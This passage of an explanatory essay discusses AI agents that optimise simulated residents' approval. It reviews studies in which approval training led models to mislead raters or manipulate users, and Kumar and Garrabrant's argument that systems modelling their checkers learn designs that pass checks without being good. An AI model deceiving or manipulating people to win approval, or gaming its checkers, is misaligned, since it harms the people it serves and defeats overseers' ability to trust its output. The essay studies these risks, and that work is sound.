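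The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce manipulation. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were not typical of real ones, and the researchers concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiments show that approval training can produce manipulation when some raters reward it, but they don't measure how common such raters are.

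Evidence from real raters is more disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to score well on automatic stand-ins for human judgement, then asked people to check the answers under time limits. The share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 points on reading questions and 18 points on programming.

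But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the original study that made its training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users and does not dismiss the general risk. Chandna and colleagues describe their evidence as partial, but it is enough to make the original figures a poor guide to how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

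*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to Hibbard's repaired design, because its simulated raters keep the same character throughout and judge each pair of messages afresh. Two small models learned to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that 20 simulated people would prefer. Although the models were told to stay truthful, harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. The increases were often large relative to the starting rates, though small in absolute terms. In the most extreme case, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent.

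Some of the influence carried over to real people. Participants preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. Deception probably explains little of this advantage, because the share of pitches with misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Most of the gain presumably came from more appealing writing. An agent that optimised futures against simulated residents could similarly find ways to present those futures that sway real residents, even if every detail were true.

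Simulated raters can also react differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that language models were more sycophantic than the real users they talked to, but less sycophantic than simulated users. The simulated users became highly sycophantic from their first reply, whereas real users became so only gradually. Experiments with simulated raters could therefore give a wrong estimate of how easily a model would influence real people. If the residents in an agent's world model had the same fault, the agent might choose a plan because they agreed with it too readily.

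## How can predicted answers be checked against real ones?

Designers can test an agent's predicted answers by putting some of the same questions to real residents. If they choose those residents at random, the real answers also show how to correct the predictions. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give its simplest form:

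corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) for the people asked

Suppose the model predicts that a million residents would give the congestion charge an average rating of 0.62. The designers survey 400 of them, for whom the model predicted an average of 0.60, and get an average of 0.52. The sample shows that the model's predictions were 0.08 too high on average, so the designers subtract this bias from 0.62 to get a corrected city-wide average of 0.54. This is slightly higher than the survey's 0.52 because the predictions suggest that the 400 happened to be less keen on the charge than the city as a whole.

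This method needs a small change for Hibbard's agent, which applies the function f to each rating before averaging. In an earlier example, half the city would rate a future 0.1 and half 0.9, but the model predicted 0.5 for everyone. The average gap between real and predicted ratings is zero, so the plain correction changes nothing. If the designers first apply f, here the square root, to each rating, the average gap is 0.632 − 0.707 = −0.075, and the correction gives the right score. One answer per person may still be too few. If a resident answers 0.1 on some days and 0.9 on others, the formula requires the square root of her average rating, which can't be calculated from a single answer.

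### How many real answers the predictions save

The correction removes bias however bad the model is, but it reduces the number of interviews needed only if the model's predictions tend to be higher for people who give higher ratings. If the model predicts the same rating for everyone, that rating cancels out of the formula and leaves the plain survey average.

Weak predictions can even make the estimate worse. If predictions vary as much as real ratings and have a correlation of 0.2 with them, the gaps between the two have 1.6 times the variance of the ratings. The designers would then need 60 per cent more real answers than if they had ignored the model. To avoid this, they can multiply every prediction in the formula by a weight λ. A weight of 0 ignores the model. When predictions are plentiful, the best weight is the correlation times the spread of the real answers, divided by the spread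 of the predictions, which here is 0.2. The number of real answers needed is then

(1 − r²) × the number needed without the model

where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers. The predictions account for a share r² of the variation in the real answers, and the sample only has to measure the rest.

| Correlation | Real answers needed to match a survey of 1,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
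| 0.2 | 960 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 360 | 64% |

If the agent simulated only as many extra people as the designers interviewed, these savings would halve.

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave answers that had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, an ordinary survey needs 625 answers to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.01. Supplementing the survey with predictions from twins of that quality would reduce this to 600. A city could afford that many interviews for two plans, but not for each of the futures its agent considers.

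### What researchers have saved so far

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined whether digital twins could reduce the number of human interviews needed in 12 behavioural experiments. Each experiment compared two groups who saw different versions of a task. To help estimate the difference between the groups, a twin has to predict whether the person it models will answer above or below their group's average. Within groups, the median correlation between the twins' predictions and people's answers was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which could save at most 6.7 per cent of the interviews.

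Predicting the average effect well didn't guarantee that the twins would reduce the number of interviews needed. In one experiment, on how the framing of a choice affects people, the twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, reasonably close to the human 0.76. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins could save essentially no interviews. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated people and found that 35 compared only average answers.

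Wang and colleagues also asked whether twins could make up for the missing answers in a study that had collected only 90 per cent of its planned number. This requires a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and real answers, even with unlimited predictions. They drew 500 random samples for each experiment at its actual size, and the twins could not make up the missing tenth in any of them.

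They then tried a more favourable case, in which American Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party sees them. A person's party should help predict these answers, yet the best of six language models reached an average correlation of only 0.22. The researchers also applied the correction to a second group, who had never answered the questions, so nobody could check the result. A city would have the same problem if it used real answers about an old plan to correct its predictions for a new one.

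Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) appear to have had more success in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They used small language models to predict average answers to questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the predicted averages were off by 35 to 86 per cent, depending on the method. With 100 real answers and a well-chosen λ, the error fell to between 3 and 5 per cent.

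The result came mostly from the 100 people's real answers, because the average weight given to the predictions, λ, was only between 0.05 and 0.3. On average, the predictions added as much precision as collecting 1 to 7 per cent more real answers would have, and 14 per cent in the best case. When the researchers gave the predictions full weight, precision fell as much as if they had discarded about a third or more of the real answers.

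Their study also has two lessons for a city. With 1,000 real answers, they got the lowest error by using 200 to train the model and 800 to correct its predictions. The two sets have to be separate, because a model looks more accurate on answers it has trained on. Applying the same correction to everyone can also increase the error for some groups. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent.

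Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions about Americans' opinions and health, using the kind of facts a census records. Conventional statistical models trained on real answers to the same questions improved precision as much as surveying 7 to 12 per cent more people would. The gain from language models was equivalent to surveying less than 3 per cent more people. But a language model needs no earlier answers to the question, and an agent that asks about new futures will usually have none. In predicting how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 real answers.

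Real answers to some questions can also improve a model's predictions for others. Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the real results for part of a poll and had it predict the rest. Without any real results, its predictions were about as accurate as a poll of 31 people. Three real results raised that to 38 or 39 people, and half the poll's results raised it to 50. The gain was much larger for subgroups such as women or young voters. When the researchers supplied the overall result for a question, accuracy for a typical subgroup rose from that of a 27-person poll to that of a 163-person poll. A city could therefore survey overall opinion and use the model to estimate how drivers differ from bus passengers.

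This approach lacks the correction's guarantee because there are no real answers to the predicted questions with which to measure the model's error. A model's predictions are also worth a fixed number of respondents, so a model worth 30 respondents helps a survey of 50 a great deal but a survey of 1,000 hardly at all. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that no single number of real answers is enough for every study, because the number needed depends on factors such as the response rate and how much answers vary.

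### Which questions to put to real people

Bang and colleagues compared two ways to collect the same number of answers. Asking 50 people every question and adding the model's predictions was equivalent to surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions, and having the model predict the other half from their answers, was equivalent to surveying 72. So a city with a short list of plans should ask a few people about all of them. An agent's list is far too long for that, so its designers have to choose which plans to ask people about.

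One way to choose which predictions to check is to pick the futures on which several models disagree. At least one of those models must be wrong, but models that agree can be wrong together. When Bang and colleagues' best model missed the real result by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so questions chosen by disagreement would miss most of those errors.

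A better guide to which predictions to check is whether the real answer could change the decision. In the example with three residents, the ring road beat the charge by 0.77 to 0.73. The square roots of the ratings added up to 2.3 for the road and an expected 2.2 for the charge, so the charge needs another 0.1 to draw level. There is a 0.8 probability that the night nurse would have to pay the charge, and the model predicted that she would then rate it 0.09. If her real rating in that case is about 0.18, its square root is 0.125 higher than predicted, which adds 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. With any higher rating from her, the charge wins. The bus passenger's predicted rating of the charge was 0.81 in either case, so even the maximum rating of 1 from her would only bring the two plans level. Interviewing the nurse about the charge is therefore much more useful than interviewing the bus passenger. This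 calculation relies on the model's other predictions, so it can lead the agent to skip an important question if one of those is badly wrong.

The designers also need to ask people about futures unlike anything in the data, even if every model is confident in its predictions. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for single high-stakes questions and for populations poorly represented online.

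Choosing questions this way means the sample is no longer a simple random one, but the designers can correct for that by weighting the answers. If a resident had a one in ten chance of being interviewed, the gap between her predicted and real answers counts ten times as much as the gap for someone who was certain to be interviewed. Everyone must have some chance of being interviewed, because weighting can't account for prediction errors about people the designers would never ask.

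The most important future to check is the one the agent wants to bring about, because the agent's search tends to pick futures that its model overrates. Fresh answers from real people can reveal this because they don't share the model's random errors. This protection weakens if the agent keeps replacing plans that fail the survey with new ones. If each bad plan has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is over 50 per cent.

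### When the agent itself has a reason to ask

An agent that is uncertain about people's values can gain by asking them. Suppose it thinks drivers are equally likely to mind the charge a lot or hardly at all. The charge is worth 0.5 if they mind a lot and 0.9 if they hardly mind, while the ring road is worth 0.75 either way. The agent expects 0.70 from the charge, so without asking it builds the road. If asking would reveal the truth, the agent could choose the charge if drivers hardly mind and the road if they mind a lot, for an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825. Asking is worthwhile as long as the process of asking reduces that value by less than 0.075.

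A wrong response model can remove the agent's reason to ask. If the agent wrongly assumes that drivers repeat what their newspaper says, no answer would change its estimate of their values, so it expects to gain nothing by asking. Trusting answers too much makes it stop asking too soon. If drivers' answers are right 70 per cent of the time but the agent believes they are always right, it asks once and sees no point in asking again or listening to later objections. It calculates the expected value of its choice as 0.825, but the true expected value is 0.765.

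The agent might also fail to consider the true explanation. Suppose it assumes that residents care only about cost and journey time, but the nurse drives because she is afraid to walk to the bus stop in the dark. More answers would make the agent more confident in whichever explanation fits slightly better, and less inclined to ask.

The designers therefore shouldn't let the agent decide when to check its predictions. They could schedule random interviews that take place regardless of how certain the agent is. These would reveal wrong predictions, but not whether the agent misinterprets answers it predicts correctly.

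### Descriptions and experience

Before a plan goes ahead, real residents can rate only a description or simulation of the result. Comparing their ratings with the agent's predictions shows whether the agent predicted those ratings correctly, but not how residents would feel after living with the result. For example, a survey before Stockholm's congestion charge trial would have confirmed a prediction that most people opposed the charge, although most later came to support it.

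Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* draws a related distinction between people's actual preferences, meaning what they want on reflection, and procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as asking people whether they approve. A model of people's approval describes the procedure rather than the preferences, and so does a survey that checks the model.

A trial can check predictions about what residents will say once they have some experience of a plan. The city can introduce a charge for some months, ask residents again, and compare their answers with the model's predictions for that time. But the city learns only about plans it tries. If the agent rejects the charge because of a wrong prediction, residents never get the experience that would expose the mistake. Trials also don't help with plans the city can't undo.

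### The case against modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant think researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people at all, mainly because they worry that systems that do are harder to check. They imagine an advanced AI that designs the public transport for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities first, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, it is unlikely to have learned how to make a bad design look good, so the developers can put some trust in their own judgement. If it does model people, the design may suit the checkers better than the passengers. They compare this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the student's marks a less reliable measure of what they know.

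Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of a system's designs are good, and checkers approve 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 97 per cent of the time. But if the system learns what checkers like, so that 90 per cent of its bad designs also pass, an approved design is good only 80 per cent of the time, the same as an unchecked design.

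This objection applies to Hibbard's agent, which searches for futures that simulated residents rate highly. If real residents also rate the chosen future highly, that confirms the simulation was accurate but adds little evidence that the future is good, because the agent chose it for its high predicted rating. Surveying real residents would show whether the model had predicted too high a rating, but not whether the residents themselves rate the future higher than it deserves.

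Avoiding models of people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that developers who reject a flawed design will adjust the system and try again, and that repeating this many times also favours designs that fool the developers. They expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that models its checkers while it works.

They also argue that software bugs would do more harm in a system that knows people well. If a programming error reversed the sign of a system's goal, one built to solve puzzles would fail at them, while one with an accurate model of human values might pursue what people most hate. Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate people or hide what it was doing. And if a system's goals include the things people care about, others could try to control it by threatening those things.

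### Moral standing

Detailed simulated people might also matter morally. Kumar and Garrabrant use Nick Bostrom's term "mind crime" for mistreating them. They argue that a system that models people is more likely than other systems to create such beings, because its models may share whatever makes people matter.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show what mistreatment could involve. A company builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, and tests whether her goals are safe. It deceives her about where she is, puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see how she reacts, and erases her memory after each undesirable choice. It also returns her to earlier states in which she works better, and runs short-lived copies of her on parts of a problem. If Emma is conscious, as the evidence in the story suggests, much of this would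 be seriously wrong. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating systems that deserve moral consideration until they can resolve such problems.

Hibbard's design includes several of the same steps. The agent places a simulated resident in a future that may be terrible, records her rating of it, and restarts the simulation from the same moment for the next question. If simulated residents are conscious, a million of them spending ten minutes in each of a thousand futures would have about 19,000 years of experience in total.

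It is uncertain whether simulated respondents would matter morally. Emma reproduces the causal structure of a brain, while the agent needs only a program that gives the right answers, and a program that predicts answers by shortcuts may have nothing in common with a brain. But Hibbard wants simulated respondents who can walk around, talk to passers-by and react to what they find, which takes more detail than predicting a survey answer. Making the simulations more faithful could therefore worsen the moral problem. Real respondents can at least agree to take part and stop when they like.

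### Why models of people are hard to avoid

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive, and they explain why it is difficult to avoid modeling people. People are a rich source of information about what would be useful. Without that information, someone has to specify each task completely, and such specifications usually leave out something people care about. Even a superb system for proving theorems wouldn't be enough by itself to work out how to make the future better. Human purposes also show up in tasks that seem unrelated to people. A transport network has to suit its passengers, and even a set of puzzles contains clues about its designer. Systems that model people may also perform better, which would put other systems at a disadvantage.

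Another reply is that capable AI systems will contain models of people whether or not safety researchers want them to. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves note that training on human text and video is much more likely to produce such models than training in an artificial world. This reply is stronger now than when they wrote, because today's leading language models learn from vast amounts of human text and can already predict survey results. A system will also learn about the people who closely supervise it and correct its reasoning.

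The reply makes it more urgent to check these models, but it doesn't show that an agent should have a predicted opinion as its goal. A city could use software that predicts traffic, noise and costs to draw up plans, then have real residents rate them. The software would still need to predict how many people will drive, but not which plan residents will prefer. This separation of planning from rating would weaken if the developers later trained the software on the residents' ratings, because it would then start to learn what residents like.
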